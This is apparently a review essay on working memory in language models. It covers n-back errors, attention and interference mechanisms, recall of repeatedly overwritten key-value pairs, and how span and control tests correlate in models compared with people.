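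Recurrent networks, unlike transformers, have to store the letters, because they read one letter at a time and keep only a fixed-size summary of what came before. Gong trained a common type, the LSTM, which solved every level with a summary of 512 numbers. With 32 numbers, its d′ dropped from 8.2 to 1.8 as n increased. This looks like an ordinary storage limit, since a larger summary removed the decline. A newer recurrent design, the selective state-space model, declined from 8.2 to 2.9 even with 512 numbers. The way it updates its summary depends on the input, much as attention does, so transformers are not the only networks that can decline despite having ample storage.

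### Mixed-up letters in pretrained models

In *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer that solved their working memory tasks perfectly, yet a diverse set of pretrained language models still made errors on such tasks. The errors increased with the number of items and leaned toward recent ones, as in people. The study centres on this puzzle, since pretrained models have many more than two layers and should have no trouble with n-back if depth is all they need.

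Xiong and colleagues found that the pretrained models encode several items in overlapping ("entangled") representations, whereas the two-layer solution simply copies the relevant item out of the context. The pretrained models succeed only when they suppress the irrelevant items. Suppressing information about the items' content improved performance, so the overlap seems to be a cause of the errors.

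This was good evidence for interference, but it did not rule out the precision account, which also predicts errors that lean toward neighbouring letters. Average attention patterns do not distinguish the two accounts either. Gong describes attention in these models as peaking at the correct letter with some weight on its neighbours, but an average over all trials cannot show where attention went on the trials the model got wrong.

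Gong and Zhang proposed the precision account in 2024, and in October 2026 Gong tested it against the interference account on those trials. The test used 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At each letter, Gong measured how strongly a model favored "m" (match) over "-" (no match), and used separate sequences to set the threshold between the two answers.

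Median d′ fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. Larger models did better mainly on the easy levels. The largest, Qwen2.5 14B, scored 4.28 at 1-back but 1.15 at 6-back. Like people, the models tended to make errors on lures next to the correct position. At 2-back, the median model answered "match" to 79% of these lures, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

### Where attention goes when a model errs

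Gong used activation patching to find the attention heads that matter for the task. One head usually dominated. At 2-back, copying its output alone restored between 16% and 73% of the difference between the two runs, depending on the model. Gong then checked where the five most important heads attended, and counted a head as on target if it gave the correct letter's line at least as much attention as each adjacent line.

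When a model missed a match by answering "no match", the heads were off target in a median of 16% of cases at 2-back, 7% at 3-back and 8% at 4-back. In the remaining cases, the heads attended to the correct letter and the error came later. To locate the error, Gong trained a classifier to read the answer from the heads' outputs. In 41% to 57% of the misses, the outputs already indicated the wrong answer despite correct attention. In 27% to 43%, they indicated the right answer, but later layers lost it.

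Some models were large exceptions to these medians. In Qwen2.5 14B, the heads were off target on 68% of misses at 2-back and 51% at 3-back. In Qwen2.5 7B, they were off target on 45% of misses at 3-back. Gong left GPT-2 Large out of the medians because its top heads attended to none of the three lines. The 14B result could arise because larger models spread the task over more heads, so the top five may not be the ones that matter on a given trial. If so, we can conclude little about that model from the attention data. The criterion for being on target is also loose, since a head that gave 34% of its attention to the target and 33% to each neighbour would meet it.

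False alarms on lures look quite different from misses. In 91% to 96% of them, a neighbouring line, typically the lure's, got more attention than the correct one. Gong attributes this to the heads searching by content, although it seems at first to be just what the precision account predicts. In Gong's explanation, the heads attend to wherever the current letter appeared before, which is the correct position on a true match but the lure's position on a lure trial. Consistent with this, the heads were on target on only about 25% of the non-matches that models answered correctly, compared with 88% to 91% of the correctly answered matches.

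So attending to the lure need not be a mistake. A person might also notice a recent r, then work out that it was three back, not two. The mistake is to answer "match" anyway, and to avoid it the model needs to know how far back the repeated letter was.

Linear probes show that the residual stream contains this information. Gong trained them to tell matches from lures using the residual stream at the current letter, and scored both the probes and the models by how often a random match gets a higher score than a random lure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models' own preferences for "match" scored a median of 0.63 at 2-back and 0.58 at 3-back, while the probes for the same models scored 1.00 and 0.98 at the best layer. Even among the lures that a model had labeled as matches, the probe correctly classified a median of 95% at 2-back and 86% at 3-back.

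At the input to the first layer, where the vector holds only the current letter, the probes were at chance, so the models' layers must compute where the repeat was. This information was clearest in the middle layers and faded toward the output. It was weaker in the GPT-2 family, where at 3-back the probes identified only 53% to 69% of the lures that the model had wrongly labeled as matches.

The result is striking, but Gong's probes had an advantage over the models because they were trained on labelled matches and lures, whereas the models had only an instruction and three examples. The position information might also be a by-product of something else the model does, with no connection to the part that chooses the answer. It would then be misleading to say that the model "fails to read out what it knows", because nothing in the model was set up to use that information for this task. Researchers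 have to change the model to find out which information affects its answers.

### Sharpening attention and removing distractors

Gong tried several changes on the same sequences, mostly at 2-, 3- and 4-back. To sharpen attention, Gong divided a head's attention scores by a number below 1 before converting them to weights. If the correct letter scores 3 and its two neighbours each score 2, dividing by 0.67 raises the correct letter's share of the attention from 58% to 69%.

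To weaken the distractors, Gong first averaged the model's internal vectors for each of the 20 letters in the test. The differences between these averages show which directions in the residual stream encode a letter's identity. At every layer, Gong then halved each earlier letter's component in those directions, except for the letter n back. The vectors still encoded that something had been at each position, but encoded less strongly which letter it was.

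| Change to the model | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Flatten the same three heads | −0.32 |
| Replace the outputs of the ten most important heads with averages | −0.93 |
| Do the same to ten random heads from the same layers | 0.00 |
| Remove half of the distractors' letter identity | +0.60 |
| Remove all of it | +0.46 |
| Remove half of the distractors' content in random directions | −0.03 |
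| Remove the correct letter's identity | −1.54 |

Removing half of the distractors' identity helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and n. In the typical model, the false-alarm rate dropped from 0.23 to 0.09 while the hit rate barely changed. The effect was largest in Qwen2.5 14B at 3-back, where d′ rose from 1.60 to 3.38, higher than its 2-back score of 2.42 without the intervention. The attention data were unhelpful for this model because its main heads were off target on most of its misses, but the intervention supports an effect of interference.

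Gong also tried to replicate Xiong and colleagues' intervention, which removes a single direction. It raised d′ by a median of 0.11, about a fifth as much as removing the distractors' identity. Xiong and colleagues' gains were largest in the weakest models, whereas the gains from Gong's own method tended to grow with model size.

The comparison between +0.60 and +0.05 is a little unfair to the precision account. Sharpening changed three heads, while the other intervention changed every layer and required knowing the correct letter in advance, so it is no use as a practical fix. Gong also changed the sharpness of every head at once. Sharpening was best in only 2 of 30 cases and flattening in 19, but changing every head disturbs everything else the model does.

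Using these numbers to choose between the two accounts has a more basic problem. If attention spilled onto a lure, blurring the lure's letter would also help, so the gain from removing distractors fits both accounts. If a head attends mainly to the lure, as it does on most lure false alarms, sharpening only concentrates its attention there further. The results make it unlikely that blurry attention in the main heads causes most of the errors. It is less clear whether the model picks the wrong letter or misuses the right one, and the answer may well differ between misses and lure false alarms.

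### Why removing distractors raises d′

A small model of the decision, simplified here from Gong's, shows why the two interventions have such different effects. Suppose that the model's evidence for "match" is the sum of three parts: a signal that depends on whether the correct letter matches, a contribution from the distractors, and unrelated noise. d′ is the difference between the average evidence on matches and on non-matches, divided by the spread:

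d′ = (S + β) ÷ √(σ_D² + σ_z²)

S is the difference due to the signal. β is the difference due to the distractors, which is negative when lures shift the evidence on non-matches toward "match". σ_D and σ_z are the spreads due to the distractors and the noise, respectively. Distractors therefore do harm in two ways, by shrinking the difference in the numerator and by increasing the spread in the denominator.

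An intervention that removes a fraction α of every distractor's content multiplies both β and σ_D by 1 − α. If S = 3, β = −1, and both spreads are 1, d′ without the intervention is 2 ÷ √2, or about 1.41. Removing half of the distractor content raises d′ to 2.5 ÷ √1.25, or about 2.24.

Sharpening one head can remove only the distractor content that this head contributes. If that is a tenth of the total, even perfect sharpening raises d′ only from 1.41 to 1.56. If the head already puts 95% of its attention on the correct letter, it has little distractor content to remove. Removing random directions also has almost no effect, because letter identity takes up 19 directions out of at least 512 in these models, and removing 19 random ones takes away less than 4% of the distractors' content on average.

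The formula also implies that removing all the distractor content should be best, with a d′ of 3 in the example. In the real models, removing all of it helped less than removing half, and Gong's theory does not explain why. Deleting a letter's identity completely might damage other things the model does with the same directions, but this is a guess.

### The comparison with human memory

Both Gong and Xiong and colleagues see a parallel with interference theories of human working memory, which hold that people keep the items in memory but confuse them when they need one. The parallel is reasonable at that level of description, but it is hard to take further, partly because psychologists do not agree on how people do n-back.

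Beukers, Hamin and colleagues (2023), in *When Working Memory May Be Just Working, Not Memory*, built a model of human n-back that resembles a transformer in some ways. It stores every letter permanently in episodic memory, the durable memory for particular events. With each letter it stores a time stamp, a set of numbers that drifts a little at random from one letter to the next. When a new letter arrives, the model computes how similar the letter and its time stamp are to each stored pair, converts the similarities into probabilities with a softmax, and uses them to retrieve one memory at random. A small neural network then estimates whether the new and retrieved letters are the same and their time stamps are n steps apart. If so, the model answers "match". Otherwise it usually retrieves another memory and repeats the comparison.

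This model has no working memory store, and its episodic memory has no capacity limit. It still did worse at 3-back than at 2-back and made false alarms on lures, much like the people in a 2007 experiment by Kane and colleagues. Neighbouring time stamps are similar and the drift is noisy, so the network sometimes mistakes a letter from two back for one from three back. At 3-back, however, people caught fewer true matches when a lure was also present, while the model caught more.

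Beukers and colleagues' result supports the idea that a system can have human-like n-back limits without a small memory store. Comparing their model with Gong's language models also shows how the same errors can have different causes. Beukers and colleagues' model confuses lures with matches because its record of time is noisy. Gong's models have a nearly perfect record of position in their middle layers but make little use of it when deciding whether an item matches. A person who falls for a lure could be doing so for either reason, and we couldn't tell which from the wrong answer alone.

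Beukers and colleagues discuss another model of human n-back, by Chatham and colleagues (2011), which keeps the letters active in working memory and also reproduces the effects of both load and lures. Juvina and Taatgen (2007) built two more. One rehearses a moving window of n letters, and the other stores letters with time tags and lets them decay. If such different mechanisms can all produce roughly human behavior, human-like errors in a language model are weak evidence about which mechanism, if any, it shares with people.

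People also seem to use extra control when they meet a lure. The review *Exploring the n-back task* explains that a lure feels familiar, so a person has to suppress the urge to respond and recall the order of the letters instead. According to *N-back task revisited*, a brain-imaging study, earlier work links this interference control to regions such as the inferior frontal gyrus and the insula, which partly differ from the regions involved in updating the list. Xiong and colleagues also use the term "interference control" for how language models suppress irrelevant content. The function is similar, but nobody has shown that the models have anything like a separate control process that starts when a lure appears.

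Gong's account also rests on a single task, letter n-back, in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Gur-Arieh et al. (2026), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used ten other tasks to study how nine language models retrieve linked items from their context. The models mixed three retrieval mechanisms, and a description that combined all three predicted their output probabilities with 95% agreement. If retrieval generally works through a mixture like this, interference between letters may be only one of several ways a model can retrieve the wrong item, and its share of the errors could change with the task.

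## Recall of values that are repeatedly overwritten

An n-back sequence contains only a few lures, so it is a mild test of interference. Researchers can create much stronger interference by giving one key, such as "blood pressure", many values in turn and then asking the model for a particular value.

Here is a stream in which two keys get three values each:

fruit: pear; tool: saw; fruit: fig; tool: drill; fruit: plum; tool: rake

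The current fruit is plum. A model that answers "fig" or "pear" shows proactive interference, in which older items disturb newer ones. If the question is about the first fruit, the answer is pear, and "fig" or "plum" would show retroactive interference, in which newer items disturb older ones. A model that answers "rake" would have confused two keys, and one that answers "apple" would have invented a value. Each value replaces the one before it, so the model has nothing to calculate.

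People make such errors too. In a task described in *Working Memory Capacity as a Determinant of Proactive Interference and Auditory Distraction*, participants see one or two short blocks of words. They are then given a category and asked to recall the word from the latest block that belongs to it. If the earlier block had another word from that category, they recall the right word less often and sometimes give the earlier word instead.

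### Accuracy and the number of updates

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models streams with 46 keys and between 3 and 400 values per key. The keys were categories such as "landform" and the values were words from those categories. The order was random, except that the same key never came twice in a row. At the end, the model had to give the latest value of every key. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters.

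Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so it dropped about as much from 10 to 20 updates as from 100 to 200. The largest models still did fairly well at 400 updates, while all but one model in the next size group had dropped to 0%. To compare models, Wang and Sun calculated an interference endurance score, the area under the curve of accuracy against the logarithm of the number of updates. Among open models, larger ones had higher scores, but a longer maximum context made no significant difference.

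With few updates, most errors were values that came just before the current one, but as updates increased, the errors came from much further back. At the highest loads, models often gave one of the first few values, or a value that had never appeared for that key.

More updates also make the text longer, and the added length could be what causes the errors. To test this, Wang and Sun kept all 46 keys in the text, with 125 or 350 updates each, and varied only how many keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with two keys to under 5% with 46, so length alone does not explain the errors. However, the test changed only the number of answers required, while the number of old values competing with each answer stayed the same.

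*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner control. After 256 overwritten values, GPT-4o gave the current value in only 3 or 4 of 36 cases. When the researchers assigned the old values to a different record instead, it got all 36 right. The prompts had matching word counts, so the difference must come from the old values' link to the key in the question.

### Why old values add up

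Guo and colleagues explain the errors with a simple model of attention. Suppose that a transformer copies each value with a probability equal to the attention weight on it, and that the current value's attention score is higher than that of each of k old values by Δ. The softmax then gives:

P(current) = 1 ÷ (1 + k × e^(−Δ))

If Δ is 3, the model picks the current value 91% of the time with 2 old values, 72% with 8, 24% with 64 and 7% with 256. The current value's score stays the same, but the old values together take more of the attention as their number grows. Plotted against the logarithm of k, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve with a nearly straight middle, much like the decline Wang and Sun found.

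The formula is incomplete because it ignores the order of the updates. When Wang and Sun presented the updates in a strictly sequential order instead of a random one, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a threshold that differed between models, then suddenly dropped to near zero. They take this as a sign of a hard capacity limit. But a key can have the same number of old values in either order, so that number alone does not determine when a model fails.

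When Qwen2.5 7B answered with an old value, a linear probe on its internal activations still gave the current value an average probability of 85%. As in n-back, the model had the information but did not use it. Guo and colleagues raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 42% to 89% by increasing the attention scores of the current value in selected heads and lowering those of the old values. No answer that had been correct became wrong.

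Gong found that sharpening attention barely improved n-back performance. Guo and colleagues sharpened attention too, but they also used a separate program to find the current value and direct the attention heads to it.

### The human curve

According to Wang and Sun, beyond some point, further old values make people's recall hardly any worse. They cite a 2009 study by Oberauer and Vockenberg and attribute this plateau to people's ability to undo old links before storing new ones. In the formula, this means k stops growing. To get the same plateau, a transformer would have to increase Δ as old values accumulate in its context. Wang and Sun's models showed no plateau.

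People can also forget on request, at least to some extent. Wang and Sun tested this in models by inserting an instruction to forget all earlier updates to a key. At 100 updates, accuracy improved by less than 10 percentage points, and errors clustered around the values just before the instruction. Inserting a fake exchange, in which a user asked for the current values, an assistant answered, and the user then announced a new set of updates, worked much better. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45.

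However, Wang and Sun tested no people, and human updating tasks are much smaller. In the task planned for *Mechanisms of processing speed training and transfer effects across the adult lifespan*, people track the digits in three boxes while at most six new digits replace old ones. The largest stream for models had 46 × 400 = 18,400 values, which would take more than seven and a half hours at that task's pace of 1.5 seconds per update. Most people could not remember 46 keys even with only one value each. The tasks differ so much that we can't tell how much of the contrast between the human plateau and the models' decline is due to the kind of memory.

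### First values and last values

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last*, tested proactive and retroactive interference in 39 models. They gave each of 46 keys an initial value, followed by 3 to 300 updates, and asked for either the initial or the last value. Every model recalled initial values better than last values, so proactive interference did more damage than retroactive interference. Average accuracy for initial values was still 96% at 50 updates but fell to 27% at 300. For last values, it fell from 85% at 3 updates to 2% at 300.

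Chattaraj and Raj call this the reverse of the typical human pattern, in which new material disturbs recall of old material more than the other way around. They acknowledge that the human pattern is not universal and depends on factors such as the delay and how well people learned the first material.

The two questions may also not have been equally hard for the models. The initial values were in their own block at the start, where each key appeared once, so they were easy to find. The last values were not marked, so a model could identify one only by comparing its position with those of all the key's other values.

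The prompt is a bigger worry. In the initial-value test, its opening line said that the model would later have to recall the initial values. Chattaraj and Raj describe the last-value prompt as identical except for the final question. If they kept the opening line, they told the models to prepare for the wrong question, which would make the errors they found more likely.

The results for o1, an OpenAI model that writes a chain of thought, make this explanation more plausible. Chattaraj and Raj calculated endurance scores on which a perfect model would get about 188. o1 got 186 for initial values but only 22 for last values. A model would score 22 if it answered everything correctly at 3 updates and nothing correctly from 10 updates on. o1 confidently gave earlier values rather than refusing to answer. When a strong model fails so early and so completely, it has more likely misread the question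 than run out of capacity.

### One capacity or several

Chattaraj and Raj found a correlation of only 0.21 between models' scores for resisting the two kinds of interference, which was not statistically significant. They concluded that the two have separate mechanisms, since a single capacity should make models that resist one also resist the other.

This result depends heavily on six reasoning models, including o1, which have high scores for initial values but low scores for last values. Without them, the correlation in the published scores rises to a moderate 0.48, but one score still accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the other. We would expect a larger share if both measured the same thing.

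Chattaraj and Raj's other argument for separate mechanisms is that model size predicted resistance to retroactive but not proactive interference. Wang and Sun, who limited this analysis to open models, found that size did predict resistance to proactive interference. A likely reason for the disagreement is that Chattaraj and Raj included closed models, whose sizes they had to estimate. They list GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano at the same 2,500 billion parameters, which is hard to believe.

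Wang and Sun argue for a single limited resource, because accuracy falls in a similar way with more updates, more keys or longer values. When they made each value out of ten words run together, every model scored below 40%. They compare this to the difficulty people have remembering lists of long words. But the similar declines are weak evidence for a common cause, because longer values also give a model more chances to make a copying mistake. Even with no memory limit, a model that copies each word correctly 90% of the time would get a ten-word value right only 35% of the time.

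Interference looks like a real limit on these models, but the evidence that it reflects one general capacity is weak. The results fit the view that interference between bindings limits human working memory. *What is working memory capacity, and how can we measure it?* supports this view partly with tasks that keep all the information visible, on which people's scores still correlate closely with ordinary measures of working memory. A transformer could therefore have a limit on handling bindings even though the whole list is in its context. Showing that this limit is as general in models as in people would require correlations across many tasks.

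### Recent errors and early errors

Xiong and colleagues found that models' errors on working memory tasks favor recent items, and the models that Hu and Lewis observed gradually switching to the 1-back task would produce the same pattern. Chattaraj and Raj report the opposite when models are asked for the last value of a key, with errors favoring early values. With three updates, wrong answers that came from the correct key had an average position of 0.12, on a scale where 0 is the first update and 1 is the most recent.

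Differences between n-back and overwriting tasks do not explain this, because models in other overwriting experiments also wrongly returned recent values. When Guo and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B eight old values, the most recent one accounted for 44% of its old-value errors, compared with 12.5% expected by chance, and the model never returned the first. Wang and Sun also found that errors came from values just before the current one when there were few updates, and from the earliest values only at higher loads.

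Heavy load may therefore produce some early errors, but it cannot explain the ones at three updates. Chattaraj and Raj's streams were much like Wang and Sun's, apart from the block of initial values and the instruction about them. These two differences are the most likely cause of the conflicting results, and rerunning the test with a neutral instruction would show whether they are.

Most of the other results can be described more simply by saying that a model tends to confuse the correct item with its neighbors. In n-back, the correct item has neighbors on both sides. When the correct item is a key's latest value, all of the key's other values are older, and the nearest are those overwritten most recently.

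### Newer models

Wang and Sun finished their experiments in May 2025 and concluded that weak resistance to interference is inherent in transformers. Newer models make this doubtful. Guo and colleagues asked for one value after 256 old ones, in 36 scenarios:

| Model | Written steps | Current value given | Old values moved to another record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | none | 0 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
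| GPT-4o | none | 3 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| GPT-4o | at most one sentence | 4 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | long reasoning | 34 of 36 | 35 of 36 |
| GPT-5 | long reasoning | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | long reasoning | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 |

The newer models may do better because they can search the stream in writing before they answer. However, written reasoning did not help much in Wang and Sun's tests. In three of four comparisons, the reasoning version of a model did no better than the ordinary one, and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 beyond 12 updates. That task was harder than finding one value, because the models had to report values for all 46 keys and some used up their output limit while reasoning.

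Guo and colleagues did not run this test on the newer models with reasoning turned off, so their results cannot separate the effect of writing out reasoning from other improvements. Chattaraj and Raj did test Claude Opus 4.5 without extended thinking. Its accuracy for last values fell from 100% at 3 updates to 80% at 100 and 72% at 300, where the average model scored 2%. Interference still reduced its accuracy, but a model can evidently resist most interference without written steps, at least when each update replaces the previous value and doesn't have to be combined with it.

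## Span tests and how abilities correlate

If transformers struggle with competing items because of one general limit, models that do well on one working memory test should also do well on the others, and perhaps on reasoning tests too. Psychologists check this in people by giving a large group many tests and seeing which scores correlate. The human results are less tidy than the single term "working memory" suggests, and they are the standard for judging models.

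### How the tests correlate in people

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for. Mashburn, Tsukahara and Engle report that working memory capacity strongly predicts fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, and they count this among their most robust findings. The estimated strength of the relationship depends on the method. *Complex span and the n-back lack convergent validity* (Burgoyne, Frank and Macnamara, 2025) lists earlier estimates, including an average of 0.48 between observed test scores and a median of 0.72 for latent correlations. A latent correlation is an estimate of the correlation between the underlying abilities. Researchers obtain it by using several tests of each ability and statistically removing the noise in the individual tests.

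N-back and complex span scores correlate only weakly, though they should correlate well if both measure working memory. In *Complex span and n-back measures of working memory*, Redick and Lindsey (2013) combined 20 samples and found an average correlation of 0.20, so either score accounts for only 4% of the variation in the other. N-back's correlation with simple span was no lower, at 0.25. One of the included studies, by Kane and colleagues (2007), gave n-back and complex span tests to 129 people and also found a weak correlation, yet each test accounted for a separate part of the variation in fluid intelligence scores.

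Noisy tests only partly explain why n-back and complex span don't correlate more strongly. In data from 1,272 people, Burgoyne and colleagues found a latent correlation of 0.45 between the two. Each correlated more strongly with fluid intelligence (0.74 for n-back and 0.66 for complex span) than with the other. The researchers think complex span mainly requires people to hold on to items despite distraction, while n-back requires them to drop items once they are out of date. Most people can easily remember three letters, so the hard part of 3-back would be constantly updating them.

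Wilhelm and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a single working memory factor and found that it correlated at 0.97 with fluid intelligence. Burgoyne and colleagues object that this model fits only because it allows certain pairs of tests to share variation that the factor doesn't explain, and that Wilhelm and colleagues chose those pairs after looking at the data. Either way, psychologists can't substitute an n-back score for a span score. A weak correlation between the two in language models would therefore not be evidence that models differ from people.

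### Whether working memory is one thing

Some philosophers draw a stronger conclusion from the weak links between tests. Gomez-Lavin (2020), in *Working memory is not a natural kind and cannot explain central cognition*, argues that the term does not pick out a real unit of the mind. A natural kind is a category that follows a division in nature, as gold does, so that what we learn about some members lets us predict others. Gomez-Lavin argues that working memory fails even a lenient standard, which requires only a cluster of causally linked properties that supports such predictions.

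The argument is that if working memory means maintaining information, it is not a distinct part of the mind, because maintenance happens all over the cortex in almost every task. If it means manipulating information, then its tests, such as putting letters in alphabetical order, already involve the reasoning it was supposed to explain.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers disagrees. He holds that working memory is a natural kind because its functional and neural components are stable across people and have counterparts in other species. Many psychologists would say that the dispute does not affect their results. The Psychonomic Society's *#whatWM?* stresses that the findings are consistent and that researchers disagree only about how to explain them.

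Gomez-Lavin later took a more conciliatory position in *Working Memory Is as Working Memory Does* (2024), arguing that working memory is a label for many mechanisms and that researchers should describe each task by how much maintenance and manipulation it requires. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) similarly treats working memory in transformers as a family of tasks rather than a single capacity that all the tasks share.

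Gomez-Lavin's general definition of working memory covers only information that is "no longer immediately accessible to us". Taken strictly, this excludes every test in which a transformer has the list in its context. A looser definition that emphasizes using several items at once still allows the comparison, but makes it less obvious that human results should apply to transformers.

### Long spans and poor card sorting

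De Langis and colleagues gave span tests, n-back and two tests of control to six open models from 2024, a smaller and a larger one from each of three families. Every test had thirty versions of the prompt. In reading span, one of the complex span tests, the model had to judge whether sentences made sense and remember a word that followed each one.

The more difficult control test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task. The model sorts cards by color, shape or number without being told which rule applies. It learns only whether each choice was right, and the rule changes without warning after 10 to 15 cards. Here are the average accuracies, with rough human figures that de Langis and colleagues estimated from earlier studies:

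| | Forward, 50 digits | Backward, 15 digits | Operation span | Reading span | 3-back | Card sorting | Card sorting with strategy hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 21% | 93% | 97% | 72% | 12% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 59% | 92% | 98% | 69% | 31% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 18% | 99% | 92% | 67% | 31% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 83% | 99% | 94% | 82% | 31% | 50% |
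| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 0% | 96% | 66% | 85% | 30% | 39% |
| Qwen2 72B | 100% | 51% | 93% | 97% | 70% | 32% | 48% |
| People (approx.) | 0% | 0% | 53% | 48% | 75% | 77% | |

The models score far above people on the span tests but far below them on card sorting. De Langis and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck for these models is in executive functions other than working memory. Executive functions are the abilities people use to control their thoughts and actions. They also report that the models don't show the correlation between span and these other functions that is seen in people.

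The card sorting scores are so low that they may not measure flexibility. A model that picked one of the three rules at random for every card would get 33% right, and with the basic prompt five of the six models scored 30% to 32%. People who have trouble with flexibility typically keep using the old rule after the rule changes. The models rarely did this, because they had not learned the old rule. Their accuracy also declined as the conversation grew longer.

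The other control test, the flanker task, has a similar problem. The model is given a row of 5 to 11 letters and has to respond to the middle one. When the surrounding letters called for the opposite response, accuracy was 40% to 60%, compared with about 95% for people. A person sees the middle letter at a glance, but a transformer has to work out which position in the text is the middle. It can skip this step when all the letters call for the same response, so a failure to find the middle would look like a failure to ignore distractors.

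Written reasoning helped on the flanker task, where a reasoning version of Llama 3.1 8B got 91% of the difficult rows right and the ordinary version got 47%. It helped much less with card sorting, where the best reasoning result was 53%, from Qwen3 8B, and some chains of thought had not ended after 30,000 tokens. Reasoning did not consistently improve backward or reading span either, because the models often repeated themselves or invented items.

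The study's weakest result is the lack of a correlation between span and control. With only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. The human correlation between complex span and card sorting is only moderate, so one of similar strength in the models would almost certainly have gone undetected. In the published scores, backward span and card sorting correlate at 0.32 with the basic prompt and 0.74 with strategy hints. Neither correlation is significant, but they are hardly evidence that there is no link.

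### Why reversing a list is hard

Every model in the study recalled 50 digits forward almost perfectly, but none could reliably recall 15 backward. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports the same contrast in 15 frontier models and suggests that items interfere with one another when a model has to manipulate them. On this account, backward span measures a model's ability to manipulate items in working memory.

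Human evidence gives some support for distinguishing backward from forward digit span. In Redick and Lindsey's analysis, n-back correlated at 0.31 with backward span but 0.16 with forward span. They also cite studies in which the two directions measured largely the same thing in young adults, so the gap between these correlations may not reflect a large difference in what the two directions measure.

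In a transformer, the errors could simply come from how the model splits numbers into tokens. Many models read 528197, for example, as two three-digit tokens, which they must take apart to reverse the digits. This probably does not explain the results of de Langis and colleagues, who put commas between the digits.

The order of the output is a better candidate. A list of 15 digits has to contain repeats, so the model often can't find its place from the last digit it wrote. In forward recall, it can match the last few digits it wrote to the same run in the list and copy the digit that follows. In backward recall, that run appears in the list in the opposite order, so the model has to match it in reverse or keep count of positions. Transformers also get far more practice at copying text than at reversing it.

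Interference and lack of practice could both contribute to the errors. Researchers could separate the two by briefly training a model to reverse short lists of letters, then testing it on long lists of digits. If the errors disappeared, the backward span test would have measured a missing skill more than a limited capacity.

### Correlations with reasoning benchmarks

In the 15 frontier models, backward span correlated significantly with scores on two reasoning tests, Raven's Progressive Matrices and ARC-AGI-1. In Raven's, which Kane and colleagues used to test fluid intelligence, the test-taker finds the missing piece of a pattern. In ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker infers a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. Xiong and colleagues also found that models with a larger working memory capacity did better on standard benchmarks. Gong and colleagues had already suggested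 that n-back capacity could be a strong indicator of a model's general capability.

De Langis and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. According to the abstract in the paper's official record, span was also unrelated to problem-solving benchmarks, although the abstract in the paper itself leaves this out. But studies this small can easily disagree by chance. With 15 models, an observed correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.85.

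Size is a more serious problem than chance. Larger models tend to be better at nearly everything, so two unrelated abilities will correlate if both improve with size. De Langis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the number of parameters and average span. A partial correlation estimates what is left after taking size into account:

r(span, benchmark | size) = (r_sb − r_sz × r_bz) ÷ √((1 − r_sz²)(1 − r_bz²))

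Here r_sb is the correlation between span and the benchmark, r_sz between span and size, and r_bz between the benchmark and size. If r_sz and r_bz are both 0.8 and r_sb is 0.7, the partial correlation is (0.7 − 0.64) ÷ 0.36, or about 0.17, so controlling for size removes most of the correlation between span and the benchmark.

Correcting for model size can also remove too much. If larger models reason better partly because they can handle more items at once, the correction removes some of the effect of working memory. Correlations alone cannot distinguish the two cases, but an experiment could, for example by reducing interference inside a model and checking whether its reasoning improves.

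A working memory test's correlation with benchmarks is not very informative, because nearly all benchmarks correlate with one another. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models and confirmed that their scores on ten benchmarks share a single general factor. Almost any test on which better models score higher would correlate with that factor. To show that working memory is a separate ability, researchers would need to find that working memory tests predict one another better than they predict other tests.

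### A larger test with 54 models

The closest study to this is *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which gave text versions of 13 psychological tests to 54 open models and compared the results with published human data. It grouped three of the tests (digit span, n-back and operation span) under working memory. The other ten covered cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition (judging one's own knowledge).

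The weighted combination of test scores that captured the most variation among models accounted for 39% of it and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. Much of what the tests have in common therefore seems to vary with model size.

Digit span and n-back correlated at 0.08 in the models and 0.32 in a group of 345 people. The model estimate is too uncertain to show that the two tests are related in people but not in models. Even if the 54 models were independent, the uncertainty around 0.08 would run from about −0.20 to 0.34, which includes the human figure.

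The 54 models are also not independent, because they belong to 23 families whose members usually share much of their design and training data. Hou and colleagues therefore resampled whole families when they estimated uncertainty. They measured how much more strongly tests correlate within a category than between categories. The figure was 0.16 for people and −0.02 for models, but the interval for the gap between people and models ran from −0.10 to 0.37. Because that interval includes zero, the models could be like people in this respect.

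Hou and colleagues also tested whether the categories help predict scores. They predicted each family's scores from what they had learned about the other families, first using general performance on the other tests, then adding scores from tests in the same category. The added scores reduced the error by only 3%, which was not reliably different from zero. When they tried every other way of sorting the 13 tests into categories of the same sizes, 15% of the groupings did at least as well.

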